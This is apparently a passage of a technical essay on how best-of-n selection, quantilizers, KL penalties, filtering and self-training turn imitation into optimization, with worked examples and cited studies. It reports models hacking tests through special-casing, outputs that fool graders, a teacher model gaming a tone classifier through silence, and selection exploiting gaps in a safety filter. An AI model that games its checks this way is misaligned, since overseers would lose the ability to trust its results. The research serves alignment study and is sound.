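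### No output becomes more than n times as likely

Best-of-n can return an output y only if at least one of the n draws is y. Each draw is y with probability q(y), so the chance that at least one of them is y can't exceed n × q(y). The same reasoning applies to any group of outputs, such as all letters that contain a false promise.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability when no two outputs have the same score. Let F(y) be the chance that a single draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the chance that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-n returns y when all n draws score no higher than y but not all of them score lower, which has probability

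F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ.

Let q(y) be the probability of drawing output y in a single sample. If y is extremely rare and at the very top of the ranking, the probability that it is the best of n samples is close to n × q(y). If it is equally rare but in the middle of the ranking, the probability is about n × 0.5ⁿ⁻¹ × q(y), which is less than q(y) once n reaches 3.

The usual measure of the total change is the KL divergence from the selected policy to the imitator. Suppose every single output is very rare, as is true of long texts. The rank u of a random output, meaning the share of outputs that score lower, is then spread evenly between 0 and 1. The highest of n ranks has density n × uⁿ⁻¹, which is also the factor by which selection multiplies the probability of an output at rank u. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected outputs gives ln n + (n − 1) × E[ln u]. The average of ln u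 for the highest of n ranks is −1/n, so

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

This is about 0.6 nats for n = 4, 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula, which researchers had treated as always exact, is in general only an upper limit on the KL divergence. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. Selection can at most make the better output certain, which gives a KL divergence of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. For the parcel clerk, who has only four possible actions, best-of-16 has a KL divergence of about 0.36 nats, while the formula gives 1.8. If no output has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, so for best-of-1,000 it is accurate to within 0.002 nats when no output has a probability above one in a billion.

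Capping KL divergence at 5.9 nats constrains rare events much less than capping the increase in any action's probability at a factor of 1,000. If the imitator takes an action with probability one in a million, some policies within 5.9 nats of it take that action about 48% of the time, while best-of-1,000 takes it at most 0.1% of the time. KL divergence is an average, so a policy can stay within the limit while greatly raising the probability of one rare action, if it changes little else.

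### Quantilizers

In a 2016 paper, Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), based a design for safer AI on a limit of this kind. MIRI's 2015 announcement of the work, *New paper*, illustrates the problem with the example of an AI that maximizes its stock market winnings regardless of whether it causes a crash. Taylor's quantilizer ranks the actions of a base policy by their score and picks at random from the top fraction f, in proportion to how often the base policy takes them. It is identical to the base policy when f = 1 and approaches a maximizer as f shrinks toward zero.

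The safety guarantee follows from similar arithmetic. The quantilizer multiplies the probability of each action in the top fraction f by 1/f and drops all the others. Let c(a) be the harm from action a, which is never negative. If the base policy's average harm is C, the quantilizer's average harm is at most C/f. This limit holds for every non-negative c, so nobody has to know or specify c. For best-of-n, the corresponding limit is nC.

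The quantilizer has the highest average score of any policy that never makes an action more than 1/f times as likely as it is under the base distribution, because it puts as much probability as that limit allows on the highest-scoring actions. Best-of-1,000 is less efficient than the quantilizer with f = 1/1,000, because about 37% of the time none of its 1,000 draws is in the top thousandth and it returns a lower-scoring action.

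Suppose people cause some harm once in a million actions. If the base policy imitates them exactly, the harm occurs at most once in a thousand actions under best-of-1,000 or a quantilizer with f = 0.001. The rate comes close to this limit only if the score ranks the harmful action above almost everything else. If the score is unrelated to the harm, the rate stays at one in a million, and if harmful actions score badly, selection makes them rarer.

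The post *explained simply quantilizers* suggests choosing the fraction according to one's tolerance for risk. It argues that a quantilizer has a minuscule chance of doing something extreme because it picks from many mild actions and very few extreme ones. That is true only if extreme actions are still rare among the top scorers.

The limit doesn't help with common harms. If people cause a harm once in 1,000 actions, the limit for best-of-1,000 is 100%, and the actual rate could be as high as 63%. A company that imitates advertising writers gets little protection from exaggerated claims, because people make them often.

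Repetition also weakens the guarantee. At one harm per 1,000 letters, an imitator that answers a million letters a day could cause 1,000 harms a day, where plain sampling would cause one. The damage can grow much faster if the developer selects at every step instead of once at the end. Choosing between two complete plans makes any plan at most twice as likely, but choosing between two options at each of 20 steps can make a particular plan 2²⁰, or about a million, times as likely.

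Finally, the limit is relative to how often the imitator causes the harm, not how often the people it copies do. Suppose people cause the harm once in a million actions, but an imperfect imitator causes it once in a thousand, an error that barely affects its log-loss. Picking the best of 1,000 samples from the imitator could then cause the harm 63% of the time.

### How much selection helps in practice

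Experiments by Gao and colleagues also show how the benefit of selection changes with n. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgment, so they could score huge numbers of outputs without paying people to read them. The starting policies were GPT-3 models trained to imitate human demonstrations. The gold model had 6 billion parameters, and the proxy reward models had between 3 million and 3 billion. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the proxies trained on 90% of these comparisons.

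Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and set the average gold score of plain sampling to zero. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score R follows

R = d × (α − β × d).

The constant α measures how quickly selection helps at first, and β measures how much the proxy's errors reduce that benefit later. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

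The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If the peak is at n = 100, the formula still gives 92% of the maximum gain at n = 1,000, and the gain doesn't disappear until n is about five million. KL divergence grows with the logarithm of n, so drawing ten times too many samples wastes a lot of computation but does little harm to the average output.

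Larger proxies had a smaller β, so more selection was possible before the gold score began to fall. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger policy didn't help in the same way. When Gao and colleagues replaced a 1.2-billion-parameter policy with a 6-billion-parameter one, the initial outputs were better, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly unchanged. They suggest this may be because a larger policy only models the human demonstrations more accurately, in which case better imitation doesn't make later selection safer.

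They also trained policies on the proxies with reinforcement learning, for which the formula is R = d × (α − β × ln d). Reinforcement learning took much more KL divergence than best-of-n to raise the gold score, and also to lower it again. The two methods looked more alike when compared at the same proxy score, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare the optimization pressure of different methods. A policy can exploit a score with a very small change, even though much larger changes may not affect any score.

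The experiment uses a gold model with the same design as the proxies in place of a person, so it leaves out any mismatch between the gold model's scores and what people want. Gao and colleagues also warn that their curves may not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate the proxy.

### Better scores or gentler selection

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explain why more samples first help and then hurt. Let ε be the typical error of the reward model on ordinary outputs (the root of the average squared error). No output becomes more than n times as likely, so the average squared error on selected outputs can grow by a factor of at most n. The typical error therefore grows by at most √n. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the selected output falls short of a good comparison policy by at most

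C/n + √n × ε,

where C is larger if the imitator rarely produces outputs like those of the comparison policy. The first term shrinks as the chance of drawing a good output improves, while the second grows. If ε is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the second term is 0.2 at n = 16 and reaches 1 at n = 400, where the guarantee is empty. Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases the actual loss grows at this rate.

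They tested best-of-8,192 with Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, on school arithmetic (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH), and mathematics and chemistry questions from the MMLU test. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy compared with plain sampling.

| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 | −5.6 | +3.3 |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | +4.1 | +7.6 | +15.4 |
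| Llama-RM, 3 billion | +12.1 | +25.4 | +41.7 |
| Armo-RM, 7 billion | +13.1 | +16.2 | +21.7 |

Even this much selection reduced accuracy only with the weakest reward model, and the drop on MMLU was barely larger than its margin of error. On these tasks, the quality of the score mattered more than the amount of selection. But each problem had a definite right answer, and Huang and colleagues expect that best-of-n could perform worse under stricter tests, such as checking whole proofs.

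Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, limits optimization pressure independently of the number of samples. It gives no weight to outputs below a certain score and weights the rest in proportion to how far they exceed it. The developer sets a parameter that caps how much more likely any output can become, so extra samples make the method more precise without adding optimization pressure. With the weakest reward model, it raised accuracy on GSM8K by 0.9%, while best-of-n lowered it by 5.6%. With the better reward models, the two methods often did about equally well.

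In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) look for the number of samples at which the true reward stops rising. They also study soft best-of-n, which picks one of the n outputs at random, with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). At λ = 0 this is plain imitation, and at very large λ it is ordinary best-of-n. Their tuning method, HedgeTune, finds the best setting using a set of outputs with both proxy and true scores, so a developer who can't measure true quality at all can't use it.

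The search is easier if the true reward changes direction at most once as n grows. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that this holds for any bounded true reward, but the theorem is too general as stated. Suppose the bottom 90% of outputs by proxy score are worthless, the next 9.9% are good, the next 0.099% are worthless and the top 0.001% are good. Best-of-n then returns a good output 95% of the time at n = 40, about 6% of the time at n = 5,000 and almost always at n = 1,000,000. The conclusion holds if the average true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. That may be a reasonable assumption for many reward models, but a developer would have to check it.

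Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, judge best-of-n by how often people would prefer its output to another, instead of by the output's average true reward. They argue that this is closer to how developers train and test reward models. By this measure, best-of-n can still exploit errors in the reward model, but they offer a variant that they prove does not. They also prove that earlier alternatives to best-of-n do worse than necessary at winning such comparisons.

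Adding a safety check before selection doesn't remove the problem. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) considers a learned filter that rejects unsafe outputs before a reward model picks the best of the rest. Any unsafe outputs that the filter wrongly accepts can still be picked, and selection may favor them. Suppose 1% of outputs are unsafe and the filter rejects 99% of these without rejecting any safe outputs. About one in 9,900 accepted outputs is then unsafe. If unsafe outputs get the highest rewards, the best of 1,000 accepted outputs is unsafe nearly 10% of the time, compared with 1% with no filter and no selection.

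### Does staying close to an imitator protect against stronger optimization?

Best-of-n becomes expensive as n grows, so developers who want more optimization use reinforcement learning. They usually subtract a penalty in proportion to the KL divergence from the imitator, so that training maximizes

average score − b × KL.

The best policy under this rule multiplies each output's probability by e^(score/b) and rescales the results to sum to one. With b = 0.1, the clerk's imitator would make the false promise in about 76% of letters, since each extra rating point multiplies an output's weight before rescaling by e^10, or about 22,000. The rule sets no fixed limit on how much an output's probability can grow, unlike picking the best of n samples, which can multiply it by at most n.

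Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like stopping training early. It made the gold score level off sooner, but at any given KL divergence the gold score was no higher than without the penalty. They caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

Kwa and colleagues show that a KL penalty can fail completely when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. If the imitator's outputs score above t with probability 1/t³, they score above one million once in 10¹⁸ outputs. A policy that produces such scores once in 100,000 outputs, and otherwise acts like the imitator, gains at least 10 points of average score. Its KL divergence from the imitator is only about 0.0003 nats. If those scores come from errors, the true value of its outputs is practically unchanged. By going further into the tail, a policy can make the average proxy score arbitrarily high while the KL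 divergence shrinks toward zero. Best-of-n can't do this, because it multiplies the probability of such outputs by at most n.

If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty instead raises the true value of the best policy without limit. Kwa and colleagues looked for the dangerous case in a real reward model by searching for strings with unusually high scores. Using the best string they found in 1% of outputs would require about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. That string was therefore not dangerous, but they did not search every possible string.

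Kwa and colleagues think the decline that Gao and colleagues measured occurred because a reward model's errors depend on the answer's quality, since whatever makes the model overrate an answer may also make the answer bad. They also say OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the public ones they tested. They recommend bounded or light-tailed rewards where these don't distort the goal. Using an output's rank instead of its raw score is one way to bound the reward. Khalaf and colleagues show that the best KL-penalized policy for a rank-based reward is almost identical to best-of-n with a random number of draws, with a gap of at most 0.007 nats.

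*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen et al.) points out another weakness: a policy can be close to the imitator in KL divergence, and the imitator close to people, without the policy being close to people. An imitator that occasionally deletes customer records can have a low log-loss even if people never delete them. A trained policy that behaves exactly like this imitator has a KL penalty of zero, but its KL divergence from the people is infinite.

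The paper's main theorem concerns an imitator based on the universal prior. For each program that models the demonstrator, there is another that behaves the same way until some event E happens, then maximizes the reward. Both fit the data equally well until E happens, and the second is longer only by the instructions for recognizing E and maximizing the reward. If these take 20 bits, the second program has about a millionth of the first's weight once E happens. A policy trained with reinforcement learning can wait for E and then follow the second program for any length of time, with a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most about 14 nats.

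More demonstrations help very little, because they only rule out events that have already happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

How much the theorem matters in practice depends on the number of extra bits. Best-of-n would need about a million draws to find a behavior with a weight of one in a million, which gives some protection. If the extra instructions for a behavior took 200 bits, no feasible number of draws would find it, but a reinforcement learning system with a KL allowance of 140 nats still could.

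Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral, a language model trained to predict text. One copy played a teacher and another played a student. Training rewarded the teacher when a separate program judged the student's replies to be positive in tone. The researchers built the teacher so that its KL divergence from ordinary Mixtral could not exceed 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation. By the best-of-n formula, these limits correspond to picking the best of about 60,000 and 1.3 billion samples.

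With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which reliably earned half a point. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which left room for more replies. With 10 nats, it moved partway toward the same behavior. In both cases, it used most of its nats in the first few replies. Once the transcript contained several silences, ordinary Mixtral also predicted more silence, so staying silent used almost no additional nats.

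As a judge, GPT-3.5 preferred ordinary Mixtral's conversations to the 20-nat teacher's 89% of the time and to the 10-nat teacher's 85% of the time. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, the 10-nat teacher was more than 10 nats from the human data, although it was within 10 nats of the imitator. Silence was at least as frequent in longer conversations with the same total KL allowance, so a low KL divergence per word doesn't show that a model is safe.

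The experiment shows that a policy can use a small KL allowance to push an imitator into a simple pattern unlike human behavior, and then stay in that pattern. It had only seven training runs, and the researchers discarded one because its teacher hadn't learned to earn much reward. It also didn't involve any unprecedented event or show that reward-maximizing behavior is generally simple.

Cohen and colleagues considered replacing the KL limit with a limit on total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability of any event. They prove that this is worse, because the optimal policy under such a limit raises the probability only of reward-maximizing actions, even if the imitator is perfect. A KL limit at least rules out actions the imitator never takes.

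Their own remedy is an imitator that keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. It asks a human for help with the remaining probability. Suppose the clerk refunds, asks for details and refuses with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 under one hypothesis, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 under another. The imitator takes these actions with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, and asks for help the other 10% of the time. If any hypothesis in the set assigns zero probability to the clerk deleting records, the imitator never deletes them.

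As long as the true human policy is in the set, this imitator never takes an action more often than the human would. A policy within 10 nats of the imitator is therefore also within 10 nats of the human. If the company draws n actions from this imitator and picks the best, no action becomes more than n times as likely as it is under the human, even though the imitator is imperfect.

Nobody yet knows how to build such an imitator at the scale of a modern language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate it, but they hesitate to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic, because the group might leave out the hypothesis that matters. The system would also need people available to answer its questions, although in theory it would ask less often as it learns.

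## When do filtering and self-training turn imitation into optimization?

Best-of-n sampling selects among an imitator's outputs each time someone uses the imitator. A developer can also select earlier, by training only on examples that pass some test, which is called filtering. When the examples are the model's own outputs, the training is called self-training. Either way, training still minimizes log-loss on a set of examples, as in ordinary imitation. But after filtering, the policy with the lowest loss is no longer a copy of whoever produced the examples.

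### How a filter moves the optimum

Suppose a test accepts action a with probability s(a), so it accepts a share α = Σ p(a) × s(a) of everything the demonstrator does. By Bayes' rule, the accepted examples have the distribution

p(a | accepted) = p(a) × s(a) / α.

Log-loss is lowest when the model exactly matches the distribution its examples come from, so training on filtered examples moves the model toward p(a | accepted) instead of p. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) proves a general version of this result, in which the source of the examples and their weights together determine the target. Two developers who use the same records and the same loss but different filters therefore train toward different policies.

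If the test always accepts or always rejects a given action, every accepted action becomes 1/α times as likely and the others disappear. The KL divergence from the filtered distribution to the original is then −ln α. Removing the worst 10% of examples shifts the target by 0.11 nats. Keeping only the top 10% shifts it by 2.3 nats, about as much as picking the best of 26 samples. If the test sometimes accepts and sometimes rejects the same action, −ln α is an upper limit on the divergence.

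Filtering once changes behavior less than maximizing the chance of passing can. If the company drops the second parcel clerk's refusals from the records, an exact imitator refunds the postage about 78% of the time instead of 70% and asks for details about 22% of the time instead of 20%, keeping her ratio of seven refunds to two requests. A policy that maximized its pass rate could refund every time or ask every time, since both actions always pass. If the company instead keeps the top fraction f of her actions by some score, an exact imitator of those actions is Taylor's quantilizer, with the clerk as the base policy.

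### Several rounds

A second round with the same reliable test changes nothing, because every output already passes. The shift grows if the test becomes stricter. Suppose the developer trains the model on the top 10% of its outputs, samples from the new model, trains on the top 10% of those, and continues for five rounds in total. If the model learns each target exactly, it ends up producing only outputs from the top 1/100,000 of the original distribution. The KL divergence from that distribution is 5 × 2.3 = 11.5 nats, about the same as for best-of-270,000 sampling.

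This method applies optimization pressure with relatively few outputs. To get 10,000 training examples per round, the developer has to generate 100,000 outputs, or 500,000 over the five rounds. Picking 10,000 outputs by best-of-270,000 would require generating 2.7 billion outputs.

Repetition also matters when the grader is unreliable. Suppose 99% of a model's outputs are honest attempts, and the grader accepts half of them. The other 1% fool the grader and are always accepted. Each round of filtering and retraining doubles the ratio of outputs that fool the grader to honest ones.

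| Rounds of filtering and retraining | Outputs that fool the grader | Share of outputs the grader accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 50.5% |
| 1 | 2% | 51% |
| 3 | 7% | 54% |
| 5 | 24% | 62% |
| 7 | 56% | 78% |
| 10 | 91% | 96% |

A developer who watches only the pass rate sees steady improvement. In general, t rounds with the same test multiply each output's original probability by s(a)^t, before rescaling, where s(a) is the chance that output a passes. As the number of rounds grows, the model converges to producing only the outputs with the highest chance of passing, however rare they were at the start. After ten rounds, the KL divergence from the original model is 3.9 nats, less than after two rounds of keeping the top 10%. As with best-of-n, the size of the shift doesn't show how much damage it does.

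### Forecasting what a filtered imitator will do

People who know the demonstrator's work can often predict what one round of filtering will produce by considering what the accepted examples look like. If most well-reviewed novels by people are fantasy, an imitator trained on them will mostly write fantasy.

This kind of forecast can fail after several rounds if passing depends on something outside the output. Suppose a company keeps a letter only if the customer then drops the complaint, which happens with 40% of ordinary letters. One human letter in 1,000 demands that the customer fill in a 30-page form, and every customer who gets one drops the complaint. Among the successful human letters, about one in 400 demands the form. A manager who read them would forecast the same rate for the imitator. That forecast would be right after one round, but after ten rounds, 90% of the imitator's letters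 would demand the form.

A test of the text alone, such as a limit of 200 words, doesn't have this effect. The same letter always gets the same result, so rounds after the first don't change the distribution, and the manager's forecast stays accurate. The problem comes from trying to control an outcome that most letters influence only partly. A developer who used reinforcement learning and forbade any failure would get the form letters immediately, since no other letter is certain to succeed.

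### Methods that train on selected outputs

Several well-known methods for improving language models follow this pattern. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a model write out its reasoning before answering questions with known answers. They kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, trained the model further on it (fine-tuning), and repeated the process with the improved model. They started with only ten examples of written reasoning.

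On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the 6-billion-parameter model scored 72.5%. A model 30 times larger, fine-tuned to give answers directly, scored 73.0%. On adding long numbers, the smaller model reached 89.5% accuracy after 16 rounds of training, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on examples without reasoning.

Other methods differ mainly in where the selection happens:

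- Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) generates one batch of outputs, then trains on it several times with a rising score threshold, before generating the next batch.
- Reward-ranked fine-tuning trains on the highest-scoring of several outputs for each prompt, so the model learns to imitate its own best-of-n.
- Expert iteration first improves on the model's choices by searching ahead, as a chess program does, then trains the model to imitate the results of the search.
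- Conditioning on scores keeps every example but labels it with its score. At run time, the developer asks for a high-scoring output. By Bayes' rule, an exact imitator then samples from p(a | high score), the same target as one round of filtering. If the developer asks for a score that no example had, log-loss places no limit on what the model does.

*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) describes most of these methods as versions of one algorithm, which alternates between selecting outputs and imitating them. Singh and colleagues tested a simple version on competition mathematics and programming problems, where a program can check the answers. Models fine-tuned on their own correct solutions improved much more than models fine-tuned on human-written ones. But the gains shrank after a couple of rounds, and the researchers suggest the models may have overfit the small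 number of training problems.

A correct answer is an unreliable sign of good reasoning. Each CommonsenseQA question has five options, so reasoning that amounts to a guess passes 20% of the time. If good reasoning passes 90% of the time, each round of filtering multiplies the ratio of good reasoning to guesses by 4.5. A noisy test therefore causes a Goodhart effect only if bad outputs pass more often than good ones.

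One part of STaR removes this protection. When the model fails a question, Zelikman and colleagues show it the correct answer, ask for reasoning that leads there, and train on that reasoning as if the model had written it without help. Because the model has seen the answer, worthless reasoning can pass the filter almost every time. In preliminary experiments, Singh and colleagues found that this step substantially increased the number of solutions with a correct answer but incorrect reasoning. *Don't lie to your friends* (2025) takes a different precaution against lucky guesses. It first looks for sequences of actions, such as searching and then answering, that reliably earn a good reward, and then trains only on examples that follow those sequences.

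Zelikman et al. and Singh et al. retrain the original model in every round instead of continuing from the latest one. *CUA-Master* (2026), which trains agents to operate a computer, does the same to avoid drift. Restarting reduces the errors that build up in an imperfectly trained network. But it doesn't undo the selection, because the new examples still come from the latest model, and the policy with the lowest log-loss depends on the examples, not on where training started.

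*CUA-Master* also keeps the successful examples from all earlier rounds, which slows the selection. If the developer in the grader example combined equal numbers of accepted outputs from every round so far, the share of outputs that fool the grader would reach only about 10% after ten rounds, instead of 91%.

### Filtering as reinforcement learning

Suppose a reward R is 1 for an accepted action and 0 for any other. A policy's expected reward is then its pass rate. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, build on earlier work to show that imitating the accepted examples maximizes a lower bound on this reward. The proof, which *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) sets out in detail, uses the inequality u ≥ 1 + ln u. Setting u = q(a)/p(a) gives

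Σ q(a) × R(a) ≥ Σ p(a) × R(a) × [1 + ln(q(a)/p(a))].

The left side is the imitator's pass rate. On the right side, training can change only Σ p(a) × R(a) × ln q(a), which is −α times the log-loss on the accepted examples. Lowering that loss therefore raises the lower bound on the pass rate.

The two sides are equal when q = p, and *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) notes that the bound becomes looser as the policy moves away from its starting point. For example, if the test accepts 10% of the demonstrator's actions, both sides start at 10%. After perfect training the imitator always passes, but the bound guarantees a pass rate of only 33%.

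Qin and Springenberg propose giving more weight to examples that the current policy has already made more likely, which tightens the bound. Without a limit on these weights, each update would be identical to an update on the expected reward itself. Nothing in the objective would then preserve the demonstrator's ratio of refunds to requests, because every policy that always passes would score equally well.

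They report that their method is competitive with more advanced reinforcement learning methods and scored 66.7% on a 2024 mathematics competition. In *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025), the method raised the average score on a set of mathematics tests only from 30.3 to 31.9, and some models did worse on individual tests than with plain fine-tuning.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) gives a stronger result for repeated rounds. In its setup, people see K outputs and pick one, with probability proportional to e^r, where r is how much they like that output. The developer trains the next model only on the chosen outputs and never sees r. When K is very large, one round multiplies each output's probability by e^r, before rescaling, so t rounds multiply it by e^(t × r). The resulting model is exactly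 the optimal policy for reinforcement learning with reward r and a KL penalty of weight 1/t.

Ten rounds therefore correspond to a penalty of 0.1. If r is the customers' rating, the second clerk's imitator would falsely promise compensation in about 76% of letters, the same as under reinforcement learning with that penalty. This would happen even though nobody wrote down a reward and every training step only imitated letters that somebody had chosen.

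A small K slows the process, since no output can become more than K times as likely in one round, but it doesn't change the final result. Ferbach and colleagues prove that for a bounded reward and any K of at least 2, the average of e^r rises to the highest value the original model could produce, and its variance falls to zero. The false promise has the highest rating, so the clerk's imitator would eventually make it in every letter.

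They tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. In each round, a model generated 50,000 images, and simulated choices kept 2,500 of them. An image received a higher reward when a separate classifier was more confident that it showed an airplane. Over ten rounds, the model came to produce almost nothing but airplanes.

Mixing in real data limits the shift. Suppose a share σ of each round's training data is chosen outputs and the rest comes from the original distribution. If σ is below 1/K, no output ever becomes more than (1 − σ)/(1 − σK) times as likely as it was originally. This follows from the argument behind one of Ferbach and colleagues' theorems. With K = 4 and σ = 20%, an output can become at most four times as likely, however many rounds follow. If σ is 25% or more, the theorem gives no limit. In the grader example, taking half of each round's data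 from the original distribution would keep the share of outputs that fool the grader at about 7%.

Ferbach and colleagues ran an experiment that rewarded a classifier's confidence in any category. When real photographs made up two-thirds of the data, the ten categories stayed roughly balanced, and the average reward still rose before leveling off.

This protection has limits. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data doesn't defend against people who deliberately choose bad outputs. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) studies people whose tastes change in response to the model. Those changes move the point where the process settles.

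These methods apply less optimization pressure per round than other reinforcement learning. According to *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), training only on accepted examples tends to keep a model close to the policy that generated them, which limits its progress until the developer draws new samples. But the methods usually have no explicit penalty for moving away from the original model, and *Agent Q* (2024) notes that only the number of training rounds limits this drift. It also reports that filtered fine-tuning tends to perform worse than standard reinforcement learning, particularly on reasoning tasks. *CUA-Master* therefore starts with rounds of filtered fine-tuning, then switches to reinforcement learning to get past the plateau that fine-tuning reaches.

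### Tendencies that pass through a filter

A filter removes only what it tests for. The accepted examples can still carry other traces of the policy that produced them.

Azarbal and colleagues (2025), in *training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass the wrong test only by treating its input as a special case, which the researchers counted as a hack. They told the model to pass the tests even if this required special cases, and it hacked 28% of the time. They then kept only the solutions without hacks, checking them with another model and partly by hand, which left 146 examples. They trained the model on these examples without the instruction that encouraged hacking.

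Although none of its training examples contained a hack, the trained model hacked significantly more often than the original on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers left the instruction in place during training, hacking became less common. Filtering alone therefore worked as intended, and the increase came from removing the instruction.

The likely cause is the reasoning the model wrote before each solution. The filter judged only the final code, and 32% of the accepted examples stated an intention to pass the tests. Training on them without the instruction taught the model to reason this way unprompted. An exact imitator of the 146 examples would also copy this reasoning but would never hack. The experiment is therefore evidence about how real networks generalize from a few examples and doesn't contradict the formula for the optimum.

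Training on the same examples made GPT-4o hack more, but made GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often, hack less. Every model hacked more than it did when trained with the instruction left in. Azarbal and colleagues confirmed the result only in this programming task and a multiple-choice version of it. They had not tested training on the code alone, which would show how much the reasoning matters.

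In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that one model can pass a tendency to another through training examples that seem unrelated to that tendency, which they called subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of numbers. They then removed every output that contained anything but numbers and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student became more likely to name the cat as its favorite animal.

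Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with publicly available models and found the effect fragile. Cloud and colleagues had trained their public models with LoRA, which leaves a model's parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The effect was strongest for additions of intermediate size and disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the parameters. It also depended on using the same opening instructions in training and testing. One student named the wolf in 9% of its answers before training. After training, it did so in 50% of its answers when the instructions matched, but in only 13% when the researchers removed them for the test.

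One explanation is that a small addition can't reproduce the teacher's numbers without also changing what the model writes about animals. On this view, subliminal learning is a side effect of restricting the candidate policies. But Cloud and colleagues also found it reliably in models that OpenAI trains for customers by an undisclosed method, and Nief and colleagues' results don't show that it is absent in those models.

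Both experiments suggest that developers who rely on filtering should check how the examples were produced as well as what they contain. Solutions written under an instruction to cheat, or by a model with an unwanted trait, may be riskier than identical-looking solutions from a better source.

### Self-training without a filter

A model trained on its own unfiltered outputs is learning to imitate itself. In theory this changes nothing, but each round uses a finite sample, so rare behavior can disappear by chance. A sample of 10,000 of the second clerk's letters contains one false promise on average, but 37% of the time it contains none. A model that copies the frequencies in a sample with no false promises will never make one again.

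More common behavior also disappears after enough rounds. Leaving aside the false promises, the chance that the clerk takes different actions in two letters is 0.46. If each new model copies the frequencies in 100 letters written by the previous one, that chance shrinks on average by 1% per round, to 0.17 after 100 rounds. In many runs, the model ends up always taking the same action.

Researchers call this loss of variety and quality "model collapse." Ferbach et al. credit Shumailov et al. and Alemohammad et al. with first showing that models degrade severely when trained only on the outputs of earlier models.

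Most replies question whether developers would ever replace all their real data. Bertrand and colleagues proved that the process can remain stable if real data makes up more than two-thirds of each round. Ferbach and colleagues extended the proof to any mixture, if the best available model is close enough to the real data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proposed adding synthetic data to the existing data instead of replacing it. In the clerk example, this almost eliminates the problem. If the data starts with 100 letters written by the clerk and each round adds 100 synthetic ones, the chance that two letters differ stays at about 0.45 on average, however many rounds follow.

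Model collapse is a failure of imitation, but it isn't a Goodhart effect in the usual sense, because nothing favors one action over another. Some runs end with a model that always refunds and others with one that always refuses, but the refund rate averaged over many runs stays at 70%.

That changes if the developer samples at a low temperature. After three rounds at a temperature of 0.5, the clerk's imitator refunds 99.995% of the time, even with unlimited data. This happens without a filter because low-temperature sampling favors the more likely responses in every round.

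### Where curated human demonstrations fall

Nearly every developer filters human data to some extent, by deleting spam, choosing skilled contractors or dropping poor answers. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* treats ordinary fine-tuning as the special case in which every example has a reward of 1 and comes from a fixed source. The table compares procedures by how far they would move an exact imitator away from the behavior of the people who produced the original data.

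| Procedure | Largest possible increase in any output's probability | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the worst 10% of demonstrations | 1.1 times | 0.11 nats |
| Keep the best 10% | 10 times | 2.3 nats |
| Keep the best 1% | 100 times | 4.6 nats |
| Sample 1,000 outputs and pick the best | 1,000 times | 5.9 nats |
| Keep the top 10% of each new generation, five times | 100,000 times | 11.5 nats |

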